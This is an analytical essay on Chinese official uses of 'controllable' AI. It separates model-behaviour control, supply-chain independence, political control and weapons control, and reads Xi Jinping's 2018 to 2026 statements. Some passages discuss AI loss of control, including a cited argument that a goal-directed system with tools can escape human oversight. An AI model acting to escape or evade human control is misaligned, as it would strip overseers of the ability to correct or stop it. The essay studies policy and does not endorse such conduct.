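# Controllability as a Condition for AI Power in Chinese Official Thinking

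## What "controllable" means in Chinese AI policy

"Controllable" (可控, *kekong*) is a standard term in Chinese AI policy. Xi Jinping has applied it to AI since at least 2018. Regulators and Communist Party writers call for AI that is "safe and controllable" (安全可控, *anquan kekong*), and some now add that AI must "always" stay under human control. Officials also use the word for imported telecoms equipment, microchips and factory software, where it has little to do with how an AI system behaves.

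Controllability matters for the study of national power because a tool makes a state stronger to the extent that the state can direct it. If a government built an AI system more capable than any rival's but could not steer, correct or stop it, the system would be closer to a new and unpredictable actor on its territory than to a new weapon in its arsenal. Anyone who claims a national advantage from AI therefore seems to assume control, whether or not they mention it.

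The argument is sound but limited. Control comes in degrees, and armies and companies benefit from tools that sometimes fail. A badly controlled system might also hurt a rival more than its owner, leaving the owner relatively better off. A government can also accept the argument without waiting to solve the problem of control before developing AI. Johanna Costigan, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, addressed this in DigiChina's 2025 *Forum*, a set of expert comments from a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. She thought Beijing was more likely to promote the technology and look for new ways to govern it along the way than to forgo artificial general intelligence. Some observers expect China not to build it because they assume the Party would never allow an uncontrollable superhuman intelligence.

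The argument also leaves open what "control" is control of, and Chinese usage varies a good deal on this.

### Four things that "control" can refer to

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin research institute, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 World AI Conference that the Party sees firm human control as a precondition for the AI-driven growth it hopes for. But she added that what officials mean by control "can vary widely", and gave political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology as examples. The ambiguity is partly grammatical, because *kekong*, which joins the characters for "can" and "control", does not specify who does the controlling, and neither does the English word "controllable".

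Control of model behaviour means that an AI system does what people intend and that people can correct or stop it. Its opposite is loss of control (失控, *shikong*). Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, found no established Chinese definition of that term for AI when he wrote *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). He proposed that an AI system is out of control when it fails to operate in line with human-intended objectives, or when humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. This definition is broad because either failure is enough. A chatbot that misses its operator's aims counts as out of control even if the operator can switch it off. So does a trading system that does exactly what its owners want but runs too fast for anyone to step in. Li also lists the spread of knowledge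 about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons to terrorists as a loss of control, although the model may be doing exactly what its user asked.

Li suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. "Overall control" requires the state to organise, coordinate or plan the group's operations, while "effective control" requires it to directly order the particular acts in question. Applied to AI, overall control would mean setting a system's general course, and effective control would mean directing each thing it does. Officials who promise "human control" seldom have to choose between the two, though the difference is large for a system that acts for hours on its own.

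"Autonomously controllable" (自主可控, *zizhu kekong*) is the phrase for control of the supply chain. It describes technology that China owns and that foreigners cannot cut off. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) translates *zizhu* as "indigenous" or "independent", and DigiChina's editors explain it as independence from problematic foreign dependencies or interference. Chinese engineers use the phrase the same way. *Independent and Controllable Industrial Internet for Intelligent Manufacturing* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls for an autonomously controllable system for factories to achieve breakthroughs in technologies where foreigners have China "by the neck" (卡脖子). *Review of autonomous and controllable analysis and evaluation methods* (Xia and Yu, 2021) calls this kind of control the cornerstone of information security. The idea predates the present AI boom. According to Brookings' *China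 as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021), Xi argued for adopting foreign technology only if it is "controllable".

In Chinese AI policy, *kekong* ("controllable") can refer either to independence from foreign suppliers or to control over the risks of the technology. *Zizhu kekong* ("autonomously controllable") has the first meaning, so a model trained on Chinese chips with Chinese software could fully meet that standard and still deceive its operators. The two ideas often appear close together, as they do in Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the official summary of an April 2025 study session on AI held by the Party's top leadership body. In it, Xi calls for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software. A few paragraphs later, he calls for laws, monitoring and emergency response to ensure the "safety, reliability,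 and controllability" of AI. A quotation that stops at "controllable AI" could come from either passage.

Control of information and society concerns what people read, say and organise. Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) examines standards that China's cyberspace regulator released in March 2025 under the name of AI safety. The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity and social stability. Developers have to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions to check that a model's answers are acceptable. The method overlaps with control of model behaviour, since the same training that teaches a model to refuse a request for a bomb recipe can teach it to refuse a question about Taiwan, but the purpose here is to control what the public reads.

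*National Security after China's 20th Party Congress* (Greitens, 2023) describes how the Party places political security, meaning the security of its own rule, at the centre of national security. A *People's Daily* explainer, translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, ties political security directly to the "life and death of the Party and country". When an official promises controllable AI, a Chinese audience may think first of political control.

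Finally, control of weapons concerns who decides to use force. On 11 March 2026, in remarks reported in Tencent News' *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*, the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin answered a question about American military use of AI. He objected to letting AI influence decisions about war too heavily and to giving algorithms power over life and death. The headline includes a warning about AI running out of control, but even a perfectly reliable targeting system would violate Jiang's principle if no human made the decision to fire. Jiang was also criticising the United States, so his words are better evidence of China's diplomatic position than of its own military practice.

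### Safety, security and *anquan*

The "safe" in "safe and controllable" causes as much confusion, because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese engineers have long used it for both. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026), a computer scientist at Wuhan University, describes a safety problem as one where the system harms its environment and a security problem as one where the environment harms the system. A self-driving car has a safety problem if its sensors work as designed but misjudge a pedestrian in fog, and a security problem if an attacker takes it over through a software update. Zhao wants Chinese researchers to keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保), a word familiar from bodyguards and embassy protection, for security.

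Safety and security are related, and he does not argue otherwise. A hacked car can kill people, so a security failure can invalidate a safety argument. He complains that reviewers who see only "*anquan* problem" may check the list of hazards and never ask for evidence about attackers. Because of the same ambiguity, a call for *anquan* AI in Chinese policy may concern a model that misbehaves, a model that foreign hackers might steal, or, often, both.

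English translations hide the ambiguity of 安全 because the translator has to choose between "safety" and "security". At the Politburo's first study session on AI, in 2018, the leadership called for AI that is 安全、可靠、可控. DigiChina translated this at the time as "secure, reliable, and controllable". The English translation of the 2025 summary uses "safety, reliability, and controllability" for the same words. Someone reading only the English might conclude that Xi's emphasis had shifted from security to safety, although the Chinese wording had not changed.

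*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) measures which words appear within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict in AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, "safety" was most strongly tied to "robustness", followed by "reliability". In the Chinese texts, *anquan* (safety or security) was most strongly tied to "stability" (稳定), with "testing", "rights" and "filing" (registering a model with the regulator) also near the top. This fits a state that thinks of AI safety partly as social order. The evidence is modest, however. "Stability" (0.242) scored barely higher than "testing" (0.226), and the Chinese collection includes rules on generated content, which would tie *anquan* to social concerns whatever the leadership thought about AI in general.

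### Who speaks with what authority

Most of the many official and semi-official Chinese comments on AI do not carry the leadership's authority. A comment's authority depends on its issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy, a working rule that Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, gave to Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) is a guide based on this rule. An earlier version of the guide, 88 Bar's *Decoding the 'voice of China' through media reports*, cautioned that Miller and Swaine had foreign policy in mind and that their lists were incomplete.

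Texts that the leadership approves collectively rank highest. In the RAND study *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, Wang (2025) puts Party Congress reports, five-year plans and Central Committee communiqués in this group because leaders spend months negotiating them. Xi's speeches rank nearly as high, since the Party checks lower-level documents against them. The full published text of a speech is better evidence than a summary of a Politburo study session, which gives selected points and leaves out the discussion.

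The plans and regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, rank below this, followed by the rules of individual ministries and regulators. Standards bodies rank lower still, though they can be influential. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from China's leading AI standards body, as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks. A document's legal force doesn't always match its political authority. The leadership uses Party Congress reports to tell every official what it has decided, although the reports don't directly bind companies. A ministry's rule binds every company it covers but may reveal little about Xi's view of national power.

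The Party press has its own ranking. In the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, unsigned editorials carry the most weight, followed by articles under the byline "commentator"; both reflect views that the Central Committee has approved. Some articles carry a pen name that stands for an institution, and analysts disagree about how authoritative these are. Wang describes the pieces signed "Zhong Sheng", which deal with foreign affairs, as authoritative though often alarmist, whereas Swaine came to regard them as at best a more prominent kind of non-authoritative comment. *Qiushi*, which CSIS calls China's leading theoretical journal, prints Xi's own speeches alongside signed essays, so publication there does not by itself show how authoritative an article is. The *Global Times*, a commercial tabloid under the *People's Daily*, ranks low, although foreign reporters quote it constantly.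 Miller held that nothing in it is authoritative in any meaningful sense.

Scholars speak for themselves unless something indicates otherwise. When *China Daily* ran an interview with the engineer Wu Hequan, *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (Wu, 2026), the editors added that his views were not necessarily the newspaper's. Scholars still matter because Party institutions commission research from them while policy is being made. Wang argues that the policy debate happens in internal channels and the public sees mainly the result. An academic article may preview a policy or record a losing argument, and outsiders usually cannot tell which.

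Repetition of a phrase is weaker evidence than it appears, because officials show loyalty by repeating the leadership's set phrases (提法, *tifa*) word for word, a practice known as *biaotai* (表态). If thirty agencies write "safe and controllable", this shows that they received the instruction, but it does not make the phrase more precise. Wang also warns against counting words within one document. Analysts emphasized that "security" appears 91 times in the 20th Party Congress report, up from 54 in the previous report, but a phrase's position in the text and its history are more informative than its frequency.

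### Telling a condition from a slogan

Even authoritative sentences about control can make quite different claims. This table shows four that are easy to confuse, using invented examples.

| Kind of claim | Invented example | What the speaker is committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of advantage | "A country that cannot control its AI gains no strength from it." | Without control there is no real power |
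| Parallel aim | "We must speed up AI development and improve AI safety." | Both goals matter |
| Limit on use | "No algorithm may order a strike, even if that costs us the battle." | Some uses are wrong or forbidden at any price |
| Ownership condition | "Without our own chips we will never lead in AI." | Strength depends on home-owned technology |

An explicit condition of advantage needs a word that makes control necessary, such as "only if", "without" or "prerequisite" (前提, *qianti*). Chinese leaders do use such words. According to Brookings, Xi has said repeatedly that "without cyber security, there will be no national security". An earlier article by Wang is titled "Security Is a Prerequisite for Development". Neither statement is about AI, and Wang's title makes security necessary for development, not for an advantage over a rival. To state a condition of advantage, a sentence about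 AI has to connect control of the system with national strength. If the sentence is about control of the chips, it states an ownership condition.

Calling for "both development and safety" does not make one a condition for the other, because a government can want both whether or not it could have one without the other. The leading formula is the "integrated planning of development and security" (统筹发展和安全). Wang notes that many set phrases respond to competing priorities by declaring that the Party must integrate them. Such a phrase can settle an internal argument without ranking the priorities.

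A 2022 Party study outline, presented in English in the Center for Strategic Translation's *Uphold the Integrated Planning of Development and Security*, compares development and security to the two wings of a bird or the two wheels of a cart. A bird cannot fly on one wing, so the image does suggest dependence, but development needs security only as much as security needs development. The same chapter does state a one-way condition, but about social stability, warning that China will lose every gain it has already made if it abandons that stability.

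Small changes of wording matter for the same reason. In 2013 the Party changed its description of the market's role in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive", and Party outlets published explanations of the difference. If the leadership moved from asking for AI that is both strong and controllable to calling control the prerequisite of strength, it would be announcing a new judgement and would expect lower-level officials to repeat it exactly.

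## What Xi Jinping has said about control and AI strength

In his main statements on AI between October 2018 and July 2026, Xi Jinping called for both strength and control, usually in separate paragraphs, but did not say that strength depends on control. He named something China must have to win an advantage in AI only once. That was scientific breakthroughs, and he followed it with a call for Chinese-owned chips and software. His language on control grew stronger over the period. In 2018, control took up one sentence in a paragraph on public services. By July 2026, he was telling foreign leaders that AI must always stay under human control.

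### From 2018 to 2024

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018. In Xinhua's summary, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), Xi presented AI as a way for China to gain the initiative in global competition over science and technology. He wanted the country in the front ranks of AI theory and to own the core technologies, "firmly grasped in our own hands". Two paragraphs later, after a list of uses for AI in schools, hospitals, housing and public security, he called for AI that is 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable and controllable"). The same sentence mentions potential risks, the people's interests and national security. Xi did not describe what might go out of control or connect control with global competition.

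In October 2023, at a Belt and Road summit in Beijing, Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative. One of its principles was that AI should remain under human control, so China was making this demand in its diplomacy well before 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) still calls the Initiative his own and lists what China did next: it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution and published an action plan, both on helping countries build AI capacity, and founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The Initiative has little bearing on national advantage because its principles are meant for all governments. A government can ask every state to keep AI under control without having concluded that control makes any one state strong.

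At a Politburo session on culture in October 2024, Xi told officials that as technologies such as generative AI emerge, they must 统筹好发展和安全, the usual formula about planning development and security together. *学习语｜让人工智能成为促进共同繁荣、维护共同安全的一个重要动力源* (2026), a collection of his remarks on Dangjian.cn, a website run by the Party's propaganda department, includes only this sentence from the session.

A month later, Xi accepted a firmer limit. CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) reports that he and the US president, meeting in Lima, affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a full limit on use because it applies whatever advantage an automated launch might bring. It covers only that decision, and the two presidents presented it as a matter of nuclear risk.

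### The April 2025 readout, sentence by sentence

The second Politburo session on AI was on 25 April 2025. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave a lecture, the members discussed it, and Xi spoke. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* sets the Chinese text of the official summary beside an English translation. The table classifies each statement in the summary, in order, as a condition of advantage, a parallel aim, a limit on use or an ownership condition.

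| Xi's words in the summary | Meaning | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 朝着有益、安全、公平方向健康有序发展 | AI should develop in a healthy and orderly way, in a beneficial, safe and fair direction | Parallel aim |
| 还存在短板弱项 | China still has weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies | None of the four; a diagnosis |
| 牢牢掌握人工智能发展和治理主动权 | China should firmly hold the initiative in AI development and governance | Parallel aim, though open to a stronger reading |
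| 要占领先机、赢得优势,必须……取得突破 | To get ahead and win an advantage, China must make breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools | A condition of advantage in form, but the condition is breakthroughs |
| 构建自主可控……软硬件系统 | China should build an autonomously controllable system of AI hardware and software | Ownership condition, if read with the sentence before it |
| 政策支持很重要 | Policy support is very important (from the passages on data, industry, finance and talent) | None of the four |
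| 前所未有发展机遇……前所未遇风险挑战 | AI brings unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks | None of the four; it sets two facts side by side |
| 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 | Laws, monitoring and emergency response should ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable | Parallel aim |
| 可以是造福人类的国际公共产品 | AI can be an international public good | None of the four |

The fourth row is the most important. Its structure, 要……必须…… ("to do this, one must do that"), is the ordinary Chinese way to state a necessary condition, and the goal it names is 优势, an advantage. CSIS translates the phrase as "gain an advantage", while the English version of Xinhua's summary has "win superiority". The word 必须 ("must") appears nowhere else in the summary. Xi's other instructions use the weaker 要, which means roughly "should" or "need to". Both English versions translate most of these as "we must", so English readers cannot see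 that Xi used stronger wording in this sentence.

In that sentence, Xi says a set of breakthroughs is necessary. He mentions chips and ownership only in the next sentence, where he calls for an effort to master high-end chips and basic software and to build the autonomously controllable system. The ownership condition is therefore an inference from the two sentences, but a small one, since both belong to one paragraph on how to win. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute read the passage this way in DigiChina's forum on the session. He called it a direct response to what Chinese leaders probably see as an existential threat from falling behind, and to American policies such as the AI Diffusion Framework, a plan for export controls that Washington was about to introduce.

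The demand for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable comes three paragraphs later in the readout, and the laws and warning systems are meant to ensure it. But Xi does not say that national strength depends on it. He does not tell the Politburo that China will lose the race, or gain nothing from winning it, if its systems turn out to be uncontrollable. He also does not rule out any use of AI.

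Xi's stated condition for AI strength therefore concerns mastery and ownership of the technology. He discussed controllable model behaviour in a separate paragraph of his remarks at the April 2025 session, so those remarks do not show that China makes it a condition of AI power.

### Objections to the ownership reading

The third row is probably the strongest evidence for the opposite view. In it, Xi wants China to hold the initiative in both AI development and governance. "Initiative" (主动权) is a word about power, and in 2018 he used the same idea to describe China's position in global technological competition. In the 2025 sentence he also tells officials to improve the regulatory system just before he tells them to hold the initiative. If leading in governance is part of leading in AI, a country that cannot regulate its AI is weaker as a result.

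This is a good argument, and it shows that Xi counts governance among the things China should be strong in. It does not show that he meant control of AI systems, because "governance" can also refer to international rule-making. The readout ends with a call for global frameworks and standards, and in July 2026 Xi told scientists that China should take part in global technology governance to increase its influence over international rules. Holding the initiative in governance may therefore mean writing rules that others follow, which a country could do even if its own models misbehaved.

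A defender could also question the separation between the two kinds of control. Engineers and lawyers distinguish a secure supply chain from a well-behaved model, but a Politburo member may think of control as one quality. The two overlap in practice, since a Chinese model is neither independent nor safe if a foreign supplier can tamper with the software it runs on. But Xi used a different set phrase for each, placed them in different paragraphs, and proposed research as the remedy for one and regulation for the other. Officials who draft such texts choose set phrases with care, so the difference is probably deliberate.

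The remaining, harder objection is that Xi may have taken control for granted, as anyone who claims an advantage from AI seems to. The readout doesn't contradict this, but an unspoken assumption is not evidence that Chinese leaders state the condition more openly than others do.

### "Technology loss of control", January 2026

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo studied "future industries", which for the next five years are quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, robots and other machines with AI in a physical body, and sixth-generation mobile networks. The last of the five points in Xi (2026), *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* ("Plan Ahead for and Develop Future Industries"), is about governance. In it, Xi tells officials to prepare for "new types of risk", such as 技术失控 (loss of control over technology), 伦理失范 (the breakdown of ethical norms) and 数据滥用 (the abuse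 of data).

His reason for doing so is that good regulation should give industry room to move while still managing it well, and so create a favourable environment for innovation and growth. This connects control with strength, but only weakly, since a favourable environment helps an industry without being indispensable to it. At the start, when he explains why future industries matter, he speaks of seizing the "commanding heights" (制高点) of science and industry. He later says China is held back by technologies in which foreigners have it "by the neck", and he asks for "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) to solve the problem as soon as possible. The phrase "loss of control" also covers all the industries on the list, so it could refer to a fusion reactor or an engineered organism as well as to an AI system.

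At first, outsiders could not have known that Xi had used it. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* reproduces the official summary from the day after the session, and the corresponding passage contains only an instruction to officials to "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险). The version with the three examples came out months later, when Xi published the speech in *Qiushi*'s eleventh issue of 2026. An analyst working in February would reasonably have concluded that he had not raised the subject.

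### Two speeches in July 2026

On 8 July 2026, Xi spoke to about 4,300 scientists, engineers and officials at a meeting that combined the national science awards with the assemblies of China's academies and its science association. Hubei Daily (2026) printed the speech in full. Early in the speech he argued, without reference to control, that scientific strength and the capacity to innovate are increasingly a country's "core competitiveness" (核心竞争力), and that China must therefore move faster towards self-reliance to become a leading scientific power by 2035.

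Xi raised control in the last of his six points, on ethics and safety. He said AI and other frontier technologies increasingly act as a "double-edged sword" (双刃剑). Science should do good, stay 安全可控 (safe and controllable) and benefit the people, and officials should plan "high-technology research and development" together with "high-level security". This again treats safety as an aim parallel to development. The order of points in a speech is weak evidence of priority, but the content supports the same reading, since Xi did not mention safety when explaining national strength, or national strength when explaining safety.

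Nine days later he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai before an audience that included the UN Secretary-General and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand. The Chinese text of his speech, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Xi 2026), contains his most explicit published statements on control, in three passages.

In the first, his second recommendation to the world, Xi says AI should be humanity's "trusted tool" (可信工具). He asks governments to take seriously both the risks that arise inside the technology and those that follow from it (内生和衍生风险, officially translated as "inherent and secondary" risks). They should set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, prevent misuse, and "ensure that AI is always under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). "Always" allows no exception for a state that is losing, which brings the sentence close to a limit on use, but Xi names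 no use that it forbids. In the next sentence of the same recommendation, he asks governments to oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He does not name the United States, although American controls on chip exports are the obvious target.

In the second passage Xi turns to China's own record. He drops "always under human control" and returns to the 2018 wording, 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable and controllable). He also compares AI to a 千里马, the legendary horse that covers a thousand *li* in a day, which should run 既跑得快又跑得稳, both fast and steadily. The official English has a "fine steed" that "gallops with both speed and stability". 既……又…… means "both … and …", so the image presents speed and stability as parallel aims. Just before this, Xi makes the same point by saying that China gives development and safety "equal weight"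 (并重). The official English instead says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which sounds as though safety comes first.

Xinhua (2026), reporting on the conference, later added a rider to Xi's image of the horse, writing of 驾驭 ("harnessing" or "riding") the steed so that it runs both fast and steadily. This version is closer to making control a condition of advantage, because a fast horse is of no use to a rider it throws. Xi himself said only how the horse should run.

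The third passage, near the end, uses the construction 越是……越要……, "the more … the more", to tie the need for control to the speed of AI's progress. The faster AI advances, Xi says, the more promptly governments must improve their measures for 防范失控, preventing loss of control. The official English weakens this link to "With AI advancing at a staggering speed, we must …". Xi then says that human wisdom and international consensus should always guide AI, so that it can "truly become" a powerful force for the good of humanity. This is the closest Xi has come, in anything he has said about AI, to making control a precondition of a benefit. However, the benefit he describes is for all humanity, not an advantage for China over other countries.

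### What changed between 2018 and 2026

Xi became more specific about the dangers of AI. In 2018 he spoke of "potential risks", and in 2025 he called the risks "unprecedented". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, wrote in DigiChina's forum that this was a first for the Chinese leadership, and that safety received a whole paragraph instead of the sentence or two usual in such documents. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment considered the 2025 remarks Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns up to then. By 2026 Xi was referring specifically to loss of control.

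The wording on control also changed, from "controllable" to "under human control", which is more specific because it at least rules out the machine as the controller. Dangjian.cn lists the two formulas together under one heading. In the April 2025 sentence, a list of monitoring, warning and emergency systems leads up to AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", and in the July 2026 sentence almost the same list leads up to AI that is "always under human control". The propaganda department evidently regards the second as a continuation of the first. It is still an open question which humans should be in control. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, put the Party's overall leadership first in his own list of remedies in a September 2026 article, summarised in UDN's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*.

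Xi was still using the 2018 phrase 安全、可靠、可控 in 2026, and throughout that period he called for independence in core technologies and for development and security together. In 2025, Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was struck by how little the message had changed while the technology had been transformed. Xinhua's summary did not mention large language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence. Xi's July 2026 speech does not name them either, although he does ask how people should live with machines that have begun to think.

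Some of the apparent change in Xi's thinking may be a change in what the Party publishes. Outsiders know the 2018 and 2025 sessions mainly from summaries but have full texts of the three 2026 speeches. This does not affect the comparison of the 2018 and 2025 summaries, in which the discussion of safety grew from one sentence to a paragraph.

### Whether Xi means alignment

Specialists who commented on the Shanghai speech for DigiChina agreed that it marked a shift but were cautious about saying what kind. Rebecca Arcesati thought it contained Xi's first known reference to loss-of-control (失控) risks specific to AI. She thought the term probably referred to AI systems going wrong, but found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as the international AI safety community understands it, meaning the problem of making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

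She saw one sign that they might, since risks that arise "inside" the technology could include flaws in how developers design a model. She contrasted this with an essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, in which human control seemed to include preserving human judgement and power in general. She also mentioned press reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to Chinese open-source models. Such limits could come from concern about alignment or a wish to stop know-how leaking abroad.

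In the third recommendation of the speech, Xi says that humanity's common values should shape "the values of AI" (人工智能的价值观). This line sounds even more like alignment, but he more likely meant what models tell users about history and culture than whether a model pursues hidden goals. The recommendation is about respect between civilisations, the sentences around the line deal with cultural diversity, and "humanity's common values" is a set phrase of his diplomacy.

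Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, attributed the change to China's progress in AI. She argued that when Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and regulate applications. Now that the models are near the frontier, she said, China needs to engage with other countries' concerns to be a credible leader. She left open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and noted that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models. In her account, safety contributes to national influence through reputation, which differs from the claim that a state cannot use AI it does not control.

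Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China focused on what regulators would do. She expected more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can put out. In her view, Beijing will compete vigorously while putting both development and stability ahead of near-term gains. Her reading fits Xi's wording well, since it keeps the two aims side by side and does not require a theory of alignment. Arcesati's point that human control is a precondition of growth comes closest to treating controllability as a condition for AI power. This may be a fair account of what the Party believes, but it is her inference, and Xi did not use the word "prerequisite" (前提) or an equivalent in Shanghai.

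### What summaries and foreign speeches can show

Official summaries of all three 2026 speeches omit the strongest words on risk in the full texts. The January summary leaves out "technology loss of control". In the summary of the 8 July speech, the passage on ethics and safety keeps "safe and controllable" but drops the image of a double-edged sword and does not mention AI. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the official English account of the Shanghai speech from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, keeps "always under human control" but omits the references to a trusted tool and a steed and the call to forestall loss of control.

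Censorship of the subject is an unlikely explanation, because officials seem to cut whatever is vivid from the summaries. The January one also left out the "extraordinary measures" and the reference to foreigners having China by the neck. In the April 2025 readout, the statement about how to win an advantage is firm evidence, because someone chose to publish it. The absence of a sentence linking strength to control of AI systems is weaker evidence, because the unpublished full speech might contain one.

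Speeches to foreigners have a different weakness as evidence, because China gains from looking responsible, especially beside a US administration that resists regulation. Moneycontrol's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026) reports that at the White House on 24 September 2026 Xi told Donald Trump that the two biggest AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) paired that appeal in its headline with Trump's resistance to curbs. Xi repeated the appeal when they met again in Shenzhen in November, according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A day before that meeting he addressed Asia-Pacific leaders, and AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* reports that he presented AI as a field for partnership and a source of growth.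 He evidently adapts the message to the occasion, although the news report may have left out what he said about safety.

The January text is the best evidence that Xi's concern about loss of control is more than diplomacy. He raised it with the Politburo behind closed doors almost six months before he raised it with foreign leaders, and he gained no credit abroad from the summary released at the time.

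## Party journals, the security ministry and diplomats on loss of control

In 2026, officials and Party writers below Xi Jinping described the danger of uncontrolled AI more vividly than he did. In July a commentator on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, treated loss of control as a real risk, and in November the journal published a warning about human survival. These writers wanted control mostly to protect human welfare, the Party's hold on power or independence from foreign suppliers. When American AI executives proposed slowing down in September, the foreign ministry called the proposal "fearmongering".

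### AI as a tool without a mind

In June 2026, *Red Flag Manuscript* (红旗文稿), a companion journal to *Qiushi*, published three essays under the title *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, roughly "As AI Grows Stronger, What Do We Need More?". The editors invited three scholars to discuss the subject "for readers' reference" (供读者参考), so the essays are not statements of policy.

Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University in Beijing, wrote the first essay. He describes today's large models as statistical systems built from algorithms, computing power and data, and argues that AI is neither "digital life" nor an all-powerful black box. In his view, AI has no consciousness, value judgement or moral responsibility of its own, and people want it to extend their abilities, not to be another "mind" (心智). He makes this argument because he thinks that panic about machines replacing people, like blind faith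 in algorithms, could lead to strategic misjudgement.

If Yang is right, people have little reason to fear that AI will turn against them. But six weeks later, a writer on *Qiushi*'s own website argued that a system can escape control without having a mind, as long as it has a goal and enough tools to pursue it.

For Yang, control mainly means ownership. He lists China's strengths, including abundant electricity, a complete industrial base and millions of factories in which to test AI. He also lists weaknesses, such as dependence on foreign suppliers for high-end training chips and a habit of following other countries' ideas. He tells officials to hold the "bottom line" of autonomously controllable (自主可控) core technology, and calls a domestically owned technical base the key guarantee against foreign blockades. Yang also wants monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe,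 reliable and controllable", but for the modest reason that good regulation gives innovators stable expectations.

At the end of the essay, Yang comes closer to making governance a condition of advantage. He writes that the AI contest is on the surface about computing power and algorithms, but underneath is a test of industrial foundations, institutional resilience and a great power's capacity to govern (大国治理能力). However, he describes the decisive advantage as a country's ability to develop technology, industry and institutions together, which a government could achieve through good planning, and he does not discuss models that disobey their operators.

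The editors of *Red Flag Manuscript* do state a necessary condition in their introduction, with the construction 唯有……方能 ("only by … can"). They write that people can embrace the change rationally and improve humanity's common welfare only by keeping up with AI, upholding the primary position of human beings and heading off ethical risks. Like Xi's sentence in Shanghai about AI becoming a force for good, theirs makes safeguards necessary for benefiting humanity and does not mention national strength.

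In the second essay, Wang Xiaowei asks how people can defend "the primary position of human beings" (人的主体地位) when technology can take over so many human abilities. He worries about people who confide in chatbots because real relationships are harder, and about people who hand over their writing and coding until they can no longer do either. Following Marx, he argues that machines must not dominate people as instruments for increasing capital, and that society as a whole should bring them under public control. This has little to do with stopping a runaway program, because the danger he describes is dependence, which grows worse as AI becomes more reliable.

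Rebecca Arcesati found a similarly broad idea of human control in the essay that *Qiushi* published on 16 July, the day before Xi's Shanghai speech. On that reading, the essay, like Wang Xiaowei's, treats control as something people owe to themselves, so it supports neither the idea that control is a condition of advantage nor a ban on any particular use.

After the speech, the overseas edition of the *People's Daily* began a series on the four questions Xi had put to the conference, starting with how people should live with machines that have begun to think. In the first instalment, *当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？* (2026), Zhu Konglin of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications calls for a "red line" before the technology develops at speed, requiring that AI always serve people and never dominate them. Zhu names no use of AI that would cross this line. He considers AI itself neither good nor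 evil, and so locates the risk in how people and AI interact.

Other Party theorists are confident that humans will control AI. Wang Weiguang, a member of the standing committee of China's top political advisory body, argues in the abstract of an essay that AI is a product of human labour and is unlikely ever to replace human thought completely. He concludes that humanity was able to create AI and "will surely also be capable of controlling it" (translated by the blogger David Cowhig in Cowhig (2026), *2026: Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy*). If control is certain, making it a condition has no practical effect, because no government would ever have to wait for it. Wang also gives little support for his conclusion, since people have made many things they could not control, including financial crises.

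### The *Qiushi* website on the Hugging Face break-in

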